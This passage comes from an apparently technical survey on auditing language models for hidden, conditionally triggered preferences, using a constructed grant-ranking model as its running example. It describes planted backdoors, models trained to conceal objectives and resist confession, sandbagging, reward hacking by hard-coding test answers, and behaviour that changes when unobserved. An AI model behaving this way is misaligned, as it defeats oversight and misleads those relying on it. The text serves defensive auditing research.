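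The contrast may be due more to how the models respond than to the number of conditions. The Harry Potter model abandons the user's request and recites a quotation, while the political model only shifts the content of its advice. Its trigger z was also close to that of the romantic behaviour, which depends on distress alone. Haselhorst and colleagues report a single run for each result unless they say otherwise, so chance could also explain some of the contrast. A fair comparison would keep the response the same, vary the number of conditions and repeat the training several times.

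### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue reward by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective.

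Auditing games produce few data points because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. The researchers had only one team of auditors, so they could not estimate a detection rate. They tried several promising methods only after the team had learned which models were underperforming, and they warn that success at that stage is not strong evidence that a method would have worked during the game.

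Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit many times. Their benchmark has 56 models, which cover 14 planted behaviours and four training methods. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools and ends each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeds if any of the guesses matches the planted behaviour. The table gives average success rates:

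| Tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Messages | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | Messages | 30.9% |
| Forcing the first words of many replies | Control over the text the model continues | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | Control over the text the model continues | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text | Control over the text the model continues | 58.0% |
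| Pushing activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The agent could use ordinary chat in every case. The three most successful tools also used a second model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat (34.5% to 35.0%).

How the researchers trained a model affected the results about as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest set of models and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest set, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Access to activations helped somewhat with the easiest models but on average slightly reduced success with those given the stronger training against confession.

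In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and tools that used activations didn't help. When the agent could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent which condition to test. An auditor could try the same technique on the grant model by having it write applications and budget notices, but this would help only if training had linked the preference to a recognisable kind of text.

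Evidence about a behaviour didn't always lead the agent to the right guess. One planted behaviour was to pass programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into a few entries from a large dictionary of features, showed the agent features for the format of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the shortcut. An auditor who sees a feature for "close contest" could fail in the same way by asking general questions about fairness instead of swapping the rural address at a tie.

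These success rates also say nothing about false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour.

### Bringing a hidden preference to the surface

Some methods change a copy of the suspect model, or of the model it came from, to make a hidden behaviour easier to see. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in one small model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. Each model showed its preference on the relevant topic but almost never mentioned it elsewhere.

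The researchers then attached a small trainable component to the original model and trained this component to reproduce the suspect's output probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The component was too small to copy every difference between the models. They argue that it therefore captured the most consistent difference, which was the preference. Petri found the owl preference in 37% of sessions with the suspect and 70% with the altered copy. For the Fanta preference, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. A second auditing agent also improved, but found the owl preference in only 30% of sessions.

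The method works only if training has slightly changed the model's probabilities even on unrelated prompts. Neither version of the constructed grant model would meet that requirement, because the address has no effect on a prompt without applicants, but a trained model might. The result also may not carry over to other cases. Larger components and full copies of the model worked much worse, and Talaei and colleagues attribute part of the small component's advantage to its similarity to the way they planted the preferences.

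In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) address a different situation, in which an auditor suspects a behaviour but doesn't know when it appears. They planted five behaviours, including flattery and laziness, that appeared only when a model received a sign that nobody would review its answers. For each behaviour, they also trained a control model without it. Ten prompting techniques drew out the behaviour from both models at indistinguishable rates.

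The researchers then trained both models on examples that showed the behaviour openly, without the sign, and updated only a small share of the parameters. When they updated 5%, the model with the hidden behaviour learned faster than its control to show it everywhere. When they updated too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and when they updated too many, both learned the behaviour easily and the difference shrank.

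An auditor could adapt this test to the grant programme by training the suspect model and a control model on examples that openly favour rural applicants. The auditor would need to suspect an address preference but would not need to guess that scarcity and near ties activate it. The test might still miss a preference that is completely inactive outside its conditions, because training on cases outside those conditions can't change it directly. The success of Kane and colleagues suggests that their planted behaviours were not completely inactive outside their conditions, or that training could reuse later steps that produce the behaviour.

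### From planted behaviours to natural preferences

A method that finds planted behaviours may be detecting traces left by the training that planted them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of random web text. Even on this unrelated text, the average difference indicated the subject of the training.

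An AI agent with this information and up to five questions identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, using up to 50 questions. Details were much harder to recover, and even the first agent earned a high grade for only 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training texts share a subject, so a model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers mixed enough unrelated text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared, although some models also learned the planted facts less well. Broad training like that used to turn a language model into a chatbot left few traces or none.

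A preference for rural applicants that a model learned from past grant decisions would probably be closer to the broad case, because those decisions would be scattered among many other examples and only a few would involve ties under scarcity. Detection rates from narrowly trained models therefore likely overstate how often such a preference would be found. This objection applies less to the models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, because most of the training data was ordinary instructions.

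Planted behaviours may also resemble one another internally. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, identified five features that recurred across backdoors with different triggers and responses. They also tested a backdoor that gave harmful advice about certain countries, which they had not used to choose the features. Suppressing one of the features reduced that backdoor's success by 79%. The effects were generally weaker on a backdoor installed by editing the model's weights directly. A detector built on such features could work well on planted behaviours and still miss a preference that came from biased labels.

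Tests on behaviours that nobody planted for the experiment give mixed results. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two released Chinese models. Sensitive topics had a z of 5.01 in Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 in DeepSeek. The researchers say they can't tell from this comparison whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

Kane and colleagues had clearer success with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large search had found prompts that produced this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, false claims reached 64% of their level when all of the parameters were trained. The figure for the other two behaviours was 0%. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

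Haselhorst and colleagues state further limits. The suspect models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the prompts the researchers placed near triggers may have made the hidden behaviours easier to find. A single language model wrote the prompt groups and rated their relevance, and the researchers did not check its ratings against other judges. The signal also became much weaker when they used a reference model from a different family.

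In none of these experiments did researchers plant a preference that depends on both scarcity and a near tie. Most of the planted conditions involve a topic, a phrase or a type of user, which an auditor can recognise from the prompt. A near tie depends on how two applicants compare, so two prompts can have almost the same wording while only one contains a tie. If the auditor averaged the scores of all prompts about grant decisions, the other cases would again dilute the scarce ties. To use activation matching on the grant model, the auditor should group prompts by each combination of scarcity and closeness, and match the reference on general conversations that contain few grant decisions. If the matching prompts included many scarce ties, the reference could learn the preference too, and the difference between the models would disappear.

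## Finding the preference inside the model

Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two grant models that give the same logits on every prompt. Activation matching can flag suspicious prompts, but it does not locate the computation behind them. To find that computation, an auditor can record activations while the model makes matched decisions, look for features that vary with the rural address, and change those features to see whether the decision changes.

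### Eight versions of one decision

The auditor writes eight versions of each pair of applications by varying three things: whether one or two grants remain, whether the merit scores are equal (80 and 80) or far apart (88 and 74), and whether the rural address is in the first file or the second. Nothing else in the wording changes. The stronger applicant comes first in half of the wide-gap pairs, so that merit is not correlated with position.

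It is best to record activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. In most language models, a token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations can depend on the whole prompt. Activations inside the first file cannot depend on how closely the second applicant matches the first, and if the budget notice comes last, activations inside either file cannot depend on scarcity. The auditor should also ask for the ranking straight away, because a model that writes out its reasoning first may choose a ranking many tokens before it gives its answer.

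In each of the four cells, the *swap effect* of a feature is

S = average activation with the rural address in the first file − average activation with it in the second file

If none of 32,768 features had any connection to the address, a test for swap effects with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 1,600 of them by chance. To reduce these false alarms, the auditor can use half of the pairs to choose the 20 features with the largest swap effects, then test only those on the other half. If none of those 20 effects is real, about one feature will still pass the second test.

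The table shows where different kinds of feature would have a swap effect:

| Feature | Two grants, far apart | Two grants, tied | One grant, far apart | One grant, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One grant is left" | No | No | No | No |
| "The scores are tied" | No | No | No | No |
| "The first file has the rural address" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Masked lean towards the file with the rural address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
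| Gated lean towards the file with the rural address | No | No | No | Yes |

A fair model may need features for both "one grant is left" and "the scores are tied" to do its job, and moving an address changes neither fact, so these features are not the preference itself. Removing one of them can still make the preference disappear. In the constructed gate, an exact tie under scarcity gives a sum of 3 and an output of 1. Setting scarcity to 0 lowers the sum to 2 and closes the gate. The auditor would then have removed an input to the preference, as the edits to race and gender directions did in the hiring experiments.

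Swap effects alone cannot distinguish a masked lean from a feature that only records where the rural address is. A feature for the model's answer can also look like a gated lean, because in a gated model the answer changes with the address only in scarce ties. To identify an answer feature, the auditor can swap the merit scores in the wide-gap cells, which changes the answer but not a signal about addresses.

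The swap would also fail to reveal the gate itself. The gate outputs 1 at a scarce tie whichever file has the rural address, so its swap effect is zero. The swap instead changes a later signal that turns "favour the rural applicant" into "favour the first file". Adding a version with two town addresses to each cell reveals the gate, because its output at a scarce tie drops from 1 to 0 in that version.

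### Removing a feature and adding it

A swap effect shows that the address influences a feature, but the link between the feature and the decision is still only a correlation. Researchers can test that link by removing the feature (*ablation*) or adding it (*steering*). If ablation weakens the preference, the feature is necessary for at least part of it. If steering produces the preference where there was none, the feature is sufficient for it, at least in those prompts.

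For the constructed models, with an office that samples the answers, the two interventions should give these results:

| Intervention | Gated preference | Masked preference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it: one grant, tied | Rural applicant ranks first in 50% of runs, down from 82% | The same |
| Remove it: two grants, tied | No change | 50%, down from 82% |
| Remove it: scores far apart | No change | Logit moves 1.5 towards the town applicant |
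| Add it in the three ordinary cells | Creates a rural lean | Strengthens an existing rural lean |

When the applicants score 88 and 74, neither intervention would change the winner, so the auditor has to look at the logits. Removing a random feature of similar strength should not shrink the rural advantage. The auditor should also check that removing the candidate feature doesn't change choices between two town applicants, since an edit that damages the model's judgment of merit could also shrink the rural advantage.

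This procedure can also identify the model that has a constant rural lean but cancels it except in scarce ties. The lean has a swap effect in all four cells, although the model's logits depend on the address only in the scarce-tie cell. Removing the step that subtracts the lean in an ordinary cell would make the logits there depend on the address too.

### Sparse autoencoders

The procedure needs a list of features, and single units are a poor choice because networks often spread a feature over many units. Sparse autoencoders supply a list by learning a dictionary of directions. If a is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

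â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, b is a constant, and each f, which is zero or positive, is the strength of one entry. An encoder computes the strengths from a. Training reduces the squared distance between a and â while keeping most strengths at zero, either by penalising active entries or by allowing only a fixed number of them. A token might activate 50 entries out of 32,768. Researchers interpret each entry from the texts that activate it most strongly.

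The formula adds entries together, so a signal specific to scarce rural ties needs its own entry if its direction differs from those for scarcity, closeness and address. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a decoder that also multiplies pairs of entries, so it can represent some interactions directly.

#### Too few examples

If a dictionary leaves out a feature that has strength m and is present at a fraction p of tokens, the average squared error rises by about pm². Suppose two features are equally strong, but one is present at 1% of tokens and the other at one in ten million. Leaving out the first adds 100,000 times as much error as leaving out the second, so a dictionary with limited space will tend to leave out the rare one.

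A sparse autoencoder learns rare features slowly, even when its dictionary has room for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training signal for an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. It proposes a method that divides out this factor, but no method can learn a feature from data in which it never occurs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found an example in bird photographs, very few of which showed birds with purple underparts. The autoencoder learned no dedicated entry for them, and none of the four images retrieved for the best-matching entry showed them.

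Rarity does not cause every kind of failure. In *absorption*, a general entry does not activate in cases that a more specific entry already covers. An entry for "close contest", for instance, might not activate in scarce ties that have their own entry. *C²R* (2026) trained an autoencoder with a method meant to reduce absorption and examined its features for the 26 letters of the alphabet. Rare letters such as Q and X showed no more absorption than common ones. This result may not extend to a scarce tie with one rural applicant, which almost never appears in ordinary text, whereas even Q appears constantly.

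#### Misleading examples

Even if the dictionary contains an entry that responds to scarce ties, an auditor who searches by label may miss it. Researchers usually label an entry by looking at its strongest examples from ordinary text, which might include close elections and sports finals but no grant decisions. They would then label this entry "close contest", and a search for "rural" or "grant" would not find it. The auditor can avoid this problem by running the eight versions through the autoencoder and comparing entries by their swap effects instead of their labels.

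#### Entries that mix features

Suppose the dictionary has an entry for scarcity but none for waiting lists, and waiting lists appear in 20% of the prompts that involve scarcity and no others. If the waiting-list feature has strength 1 and the scarcity entry includes none of its direction, the average squared error on scarcity prompts is 0.2. If the entry includes a fifth of that direction, the error falls to 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, so training favours the mixed entry. Removing "scarcity" from the model would then also remove part of the waiting-list feature.

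*Feature Hedging* (2025) reported this mixing in a small experiment with two features and a dictionary with too few entries for both. The second feature was active 20% of the time when the first was active and 10% otherwise. With a weak penalty on active entries, the learned entry mixed the two features, but with a penalty 100 times as strong it did not. A dictionary with enough entries for both features also learned them correctly.

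The scarcity entry would include much less of the rural conjunction. If near ties make up a twentieth of scarce cases and single rural applicants a tenth, only 0.5% of scarce cases contain both, so the entry would include about 0.5% of the conjunction's direction. The reconstruction would omit nearly all of the signal.

#### How well dictionaries recover known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. They gave each autoencoder 4,096 entries, because autoencoders for language models also have fewer entries than the model probably has features. They scored each entry as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect detector scores 1. The best autoencoder design averaged about 0.88, and detectors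 trained with the right answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features.

The test was favourable because every feature was a direction and even the rarest had a base rate of one sample in 2,000. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the entries are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one common design accounted for 89% of the variation in the same kind of artificial data, but its entries had an average similarity of only 0.50 to the true features, where 1 is a perfect match.

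An auditor could train several dictionaries from different random starts and trust the entries that recur. This is safer for common features than rare ones. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports that, on synthetic data, how reliably a feature recurs depends on its frequency and the dictionary's size.

The auditor of the grant model can also find a single direction without a dictionary, because the eight versions are labeled. They can average the difference between rural-first and rural-second activations in scarce ties, then subtract the corresponding average from the other cells. The resulting direction could still represent the model's answer instead of its preference, so it needs the same checks on new prompts.

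### A planted trigger traced through a model

The most detailed internal studies of a rare conditional behaviour use Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. A fixed phrase is a much simpler condition than a comparison between applicants under a budget, but the studies show what an internal search can find when researchers already know what was planted.

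Most of the evidence comes from *activation patching*. Researchers run the model once on a prompt with the trigger and once on a corrupted version of that prompt, then copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the output moves back towards French, those activations are sufficient to restore part of the effect. Copying the component's activations from the corrupted run into the first tests whether the original activations are necessary.

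#### Where the signal forms

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length and found that the trigger signal forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

They also ranked *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, by how much patching each one raised the probability of the right continuation. They did this first for triggers and then for ordinary text in the target language. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both lists. By chance there would be almost no overlap. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French heads that stood out in both lists were in layers 27 and 30 of 32, long after the trigger signal had formed. The trigger therefore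 seems to reuse the components that the model normally uses to choose a language.

Removing the shared heads made German continuations much less likely, so those heads were necessary for German. Removing them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it.

If a grant model reuses components in the same way, its rural preference could pass through the late steps that rank all applicants. Removing those steps would damage every ranking, so the auditor should look for the preference in earlier steps.

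#### A signal that language probes missed

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger's signal through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information about the nine trigger tokens to the last position. The signal stays at that position until the last layer, where a block of ordinary units turns it into higher logits for French words. Patching that block alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

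The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders of its three words, and 70% of the time when the order was fully reversed. With all nine tokens in random order, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% with the real phrase. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model builds a signal for each word and adds the three together, which would resemble the sum inside the grant gate.

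They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a property from activations, to tell French from English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, even though disrupting the last position at any of those layers prevented the switch to French. The probes therefore could not detect something at that position that was necessary for the switch.

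Kulumba and colleagues' own checks weaken their description of the hidden signal as lying at right angles to the model's normal French direction. They computed that direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and after layer 5 the pairs gave inconsistent directions. The layers where the probes failed therefore had no stable French direction to compare the signal with.

The disruption test was also imprecise, because the last position produces the next word and damaging it can affect any output. When the researchers replaced the trigger's input with random noise, 6 of 10 sample outputs were nonsense. They then replaced the trigger with common English words, which kept the model coherent. Disruption still removed about 95% of the effect, and the main findings held, but an estimate for layer 3 changed from 1% to 47%. In the grant test, swapping the address is a better corruption than noise because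 both runs still use sensible applications.

The probes failed because they were built to detect ordinary French. Similarly, a probe trained on texts that openly praise rural life may miss a signal in the grant model that turns into a rural preference only at the last step.

### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for entries that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on two controls, ordinary text and plain translation requests. Without the translation requests, they could have confused an entry for upcoming French text with one for the trigger. They then removed and added the selected entries.

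These are some of their results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The *residual stream* is the running total to which every layer adds its output:

| Entries | Best F1 as detector | Target language after adding one entry, no trigger | Target language with the trigger, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15, residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82%, then 3% |
| French, layer 15, attention output | 1.00 | 1% | No drop |
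| German, layer 15, residual stream | 0.999 | At most 1% | 92%, then 0% |
| French, layer 31, residual stream | 0.32 | At most 3% | 71%, then 77% |

All the entries in the first three rows detect the trigger almost perfectly, so an auditor who stopped at detection would have treated them alike, but their causal roles differed. The French entries in the residual stream were both sufficient and necessary for the switch, while the German ones were only necessary. The attention entries were neither, so the evidence for them is only a correlation. At layer 31, the entries mostly reflected the language the model had already chosen, like the answer feature in the grant test.

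The researchers also raised the share of triggered text in the autoencoders' training data from its usual 0.02% or so to 1%. The best French F1 at layer 26 rose from 0.30 to 0.87 with one design and from 0.13 to 0.96 with another. Kulumba and colleagues' language probes failed in a range of layers that includes this one, but the signal was readable there once the researchers searched for the trigger itself.

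Some autoencoders were trained without triggered text, much as an auditor's would be if the auditor didn't know the trigger. At layer 15 they still contained entries that could switch clean prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked. The autoencoders had learned how to produce the languages but lost the connection between the triggers and those languages. The test was only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to select the entries.

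For the grant model, the auditor should therefore include many examples of ties under scarcity in the autoencoder's training data. Before removing any dictionary entry, they should also check that the rural advantage remains after reconstruction. If it disappears, the preference depends on something the dictionary left out.

### A constant lean towards calling a tool

The Gaperon triggers resemble a gated preference, while Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a masked one in *To Call or Not to Call*. They studied models that can call outside tools, such as a music service, and often do so when they should first ask the user for missing details. Qwen3.5-9B correctly handled 96% of the cases that needed a call, but only 38% of those that did not.

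The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six models, first on general text and then on tool-use prompts. They selected entries that were more active before calls and entries that were more active before requests for information. The margin m is the average activation of the first group minus that of the second. They then fitted

P(call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βm + β₀)))

Here β is the weight of the evidence and β₀ is a constant lean, like the 1.5 logits in the masked grant model. If the decision depended only on the balance of evidence, β₀ would be zero and the model would call half the time at m = 0. In all six models the fitted lean favoured calling. Qwen3.5-4B's fitted probability of calling at m = 0 was 89%, a lean of about 2.1 logits. In most models, mistaken calls were also closer to m = 0 than correct ones, as one would expect if the lean mainly decides close cases.

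However, whether the two groups count as "balanced" depends on how the researchers measured them. Doubling every activation in the second group would move the zero point of m without changing any decisions. The chance of calling at m = 0 also depends on the mix of cases. About 74% of the Qwen3.5-4B decisions used to select the entries were calls, so if m carried no information, a fit to those decisions would give a 74% chance of calling at m = 0.

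The researchers checked some of this by retraining the autoencoders with other layers, sizes and random starts. The lean kept its sign in 34 of 36 settings, but its size was less stable. Across six autoencoders for Qwen3.5-4B, the probability at balance ranged from 74% to 94% (about 1.1 to 2.7 logits).

They also pushed the activations away from calling by the amount the fitted lean implied. In Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 38% to 55% on cases that needed no call, fell from 96% to 92% on cases that needed one, and rose by 5 points overall. The method did not help either Gemma model, where the selected entries barely separated correct from mistaken calls. In the other four models, the result shows that these directions can influence the decision. It is weaker evidence for a separate constant lean, because pushing against calls could reduce mistaken calls whatever caused them.

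The same fit would help classify a grant preference. The auditor would replace m with an internal measure of the merit gap and estimate the rural lean separately for one grant and for two. A masked preference would produce the same lean in both conditions, while a gate on scarcity would produce one only with a single grant. Swapping addresses fixes the zero point, because a model without a preference must treat the two versions as mirror images.

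### A preference direction that shifts with context

Both approaches depend on a direction keeping its meaning from one prompt to the next. To test this for preferences, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, worked out a score for each task from the models' choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

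They then compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same subjects. Under Gemma's normal assistant persona, the harmless tasks scored 4.5 points higher on the probe's scale. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored 1.2 points higher. A probe trained on another system's encoding of the same conversations did not show this reversal. The reversal therefore seems to reflect how Gemma valued the tasks in that context, not the topic of the text alone.

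In Gemma, adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This shows the direction is sufficient to control Gemma's choices. In Qwen, the same intervention had no comparable effect, so the evidence there is still only correlational, even though the predictions were better. The best layer for prediction in Gemma (32) also differed from the best layer for steering (23).

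The probe transferred only partly to other personas. Its predictions for the evil character correlated weakly with that character's choices (0.24), but this was better than assuming that the character shares the assistant's preferences, which gives a correlation of −0.15. In their conference abstract, Gilg and colleagues call the representation "largely shared" across personas, but in the full paper they claim only that some preference information transfers. The correlations support the more cautious wording.

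An auditor could use such a direction to measure how favourably the grant model represents each applicant, and compare the swap effect across the four cells. But a probe trained on decisions with plenty of money may work less well when money is short, as the assistant's probe did for other personas. If that probe shows no rural advantage in scarce ties, the model may still represent one along a different direction. The auditor should therefore train a separate probe on scarce decisions and test both probes in both conditions.

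### Why a failed ablation does not clear a model

Suppose ten components of the masked grant model each add 0.15 logits for a rural address. Removing one lowers the lean from 1.5 to 1.35. If the office samples answers, the rural applicant's chance of winning an exact tie falls from 82% to 79%, which a small test would miss. If the office always picks the answer with the higher logit, the rural applicant still wins every exact tie after the auditor has removed nine of the ten components, because any positive lean is enough.

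The effect of the French trigger in Gaperon is spread out in this way. Kulumba and colleagues found that no single attention head in the early layers accounted for more than about 3% of it, and the top ten together for 20% to 25%. An auditor who tested those heads one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered.

Components can also be redundant. If two gates detect scarce rural ties and a later step needs only one of them, the preference disappears only when both are removed. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures the response to whole subsets of features, because later computation can make the features' effects reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all predicted choices, so erasing one would leave information about the preference in the others.

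The auditor can start by removing all the candidate components together. If the rural advantage falls, the auditor can remove smaller groups to find which candidates matter. If it doesn't, the preference may lie in another layer or in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A larger group is more likely to include the right components, but removing it is also more likely to damage the model, so the auditor needs to run the check on pairs of town applicants for each removal.

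The auditor can test how small a preference the procedure can detect by planting preferences of different strengths for some other attribute in copies of the grant model. If the procedure finds planted preferences of 0.5 logits in ties under scarcity but misses smaller ones, the auditor should report that limit alongside any search of the original model that finds nothing.

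## Searching when the conditions are not known

An auditor who doesn't suspect that scarcity, near ties or addresses matter has to search for the conditions. The auditor might list 20 yes-or-no conditions that could matter, such as whether one grant is left, whether the merit scores are tied, whether the first file has the rural address and whether the application arrived late. These form 190 pairs with four combinations of values each, or 760 two-way cells, and 1,140 sets of three with eight combinations each, or 9,120 three-way cells. The gated rural preference appears at full strength in only two of the three-way cells. When one grant is left and the scores are tied, the model ranks the first file first 82% of the time if that file has the rural address and 18% of the time if the second file has it.

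### False alarms in a large search

Suppose the auditor checks every three-way cell to see whether the first file wins more or less than half the time. Even if the model has no preferences, a test at the 5% level will flag about 456 cells by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The auditor then tests each cell at the 0.00055% level, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search to at most 5%. To detect a 32-point shift with 80% power, the auditor needs about 71 cases in the cell instead of about 20, a smaller increase than one might expect.

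The cells also share cases, since each case has a value for all 20 conditions and so belongs to 1,140 three-way cells. If the auditor sets each condition at random, about an eighth of the cases land in any given cell, so about 570 cases put an average of 71 in each. An auditor who can write cases freely can therefore handle the number of combinations. Detecting a smaller effect takes more cases, about 40 times as many for a 5-point shift as for a 32-point one. A condition missing from the list is a worse problem, because more cases may not reveal it.

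The auditor should then test the flagged cells again on fresh cases. The most extreme results of a large search are partly luck, so their effects tend to shrink the second time. If the auditor retests only the 20 most extreme cells, the correction covers only 20 tests, and fewer than 40 new cases per cell are enough. The new cases should use different wording, in case the effect depended on a particular phrase.

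### Covering arrays

Software testers also face more combinations than they can try. Their usual tool is a *covering array*, a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two conditions, or any three, at least once. These four tests cover all 12 two-way cells for three conditions:

| Test | Grants left | Merit scores | File with the rural address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two | Far apart | Second |
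| 2 | Two | Tied | First |
| 3 | One | Far apart | First |
| 4 | One | Tied | Second |

The saving grows with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions have 1,048,576 full combinations, but some list of 69 cases covers all 9,120 three-way cells. (A random case misses a given cell with probability 7/8, so 69 random cases miss an average of 9,120 × (7/8)⁶⁹, or about 0.9 cells. Because this average is below one, some list must miss none.) The method also works when some combinations are impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 34 valid test cases, nine of which cover every valid pair of values.

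According to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019), if no failure involves more than three conditions, testing every three-way combination is effectively as good as testing everything. Research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, examined how many conditions it takes to trigger real faults. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites empirical studies of real systems and states that tests of two- to four-way combinations can find more than 90% of software failures. That figure describes ordinary software, and a preference learned in training may not follow the same pattern.

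#### Why one visit is not enough

Suppose the office's software crashes whenever one grant is left and the scores are tied. Test 4 meets both conditions, so running it once exposes the fault.

The gated preference also acts in test 4, where it raises the rural applicant's chance of ranking first from 50% to 82%. A single run in which the rural applicant ranks first is only 1.6 times as likely with the preference as without it. Nor can the auditor recognise that result as an error, as they could a crash, because either winner of a tie is acceptable. The auditor has to repeat the test and compare the results with those from the version in which the addresses are swapped. The table doesn't include that version. Adding it means covering three-way cells, which with three conditions takes all eight combinations. To find a shift in probabilities, the auditor needs many runs spread evenly over the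 cells.

#### How the auditor divides the conditions

*M³-Test* (2026) examines tests that alter both the image and the question given to a model. If the altered image and the altered text are the two factors, covering every pair means running every image with every text. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors, a shorter list can cover every pair, but it may miss larger combinations. An auditor of the grant model can likewise treat a budget notice as one factor, or treat the number of grants, the deadline and the funder it gives as separate factors.

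Numerical conditions are also difficult because the tester has to divide them into a few ranges, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes. Suppose the auditor calls any gap of up to 20 points "close" and all whole-number gaps are equally common. The constructed preference affects the award only when the scores are equal or the rural applicant is one point behind, which is about one "close" case in 20. The cell would then count as covered even though the tests on the list would usually miss the preference.

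In an evaluation cited by *M³-Test*, tests that covered more of a model's neural activations were not reliably better at detecting defects. The paper therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes.

Researchers have also used designed experiments on language models. *TCARD* (2026) uses a small set of prompts to screen for prompt components that improve accuracy on a task, and warns that one component can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another. The goal there is to find better prompts, but an auditor could use the same kind of design to measure the model's choice instead of accuracy.

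### Searches that use early results

An adaptive search uses early results to decide what to examine next. *Subgroup search* does this with decisions the model has already made. It looks for the condition that most changes the outcome, splits the decisions by that condition and repeats this within each part.

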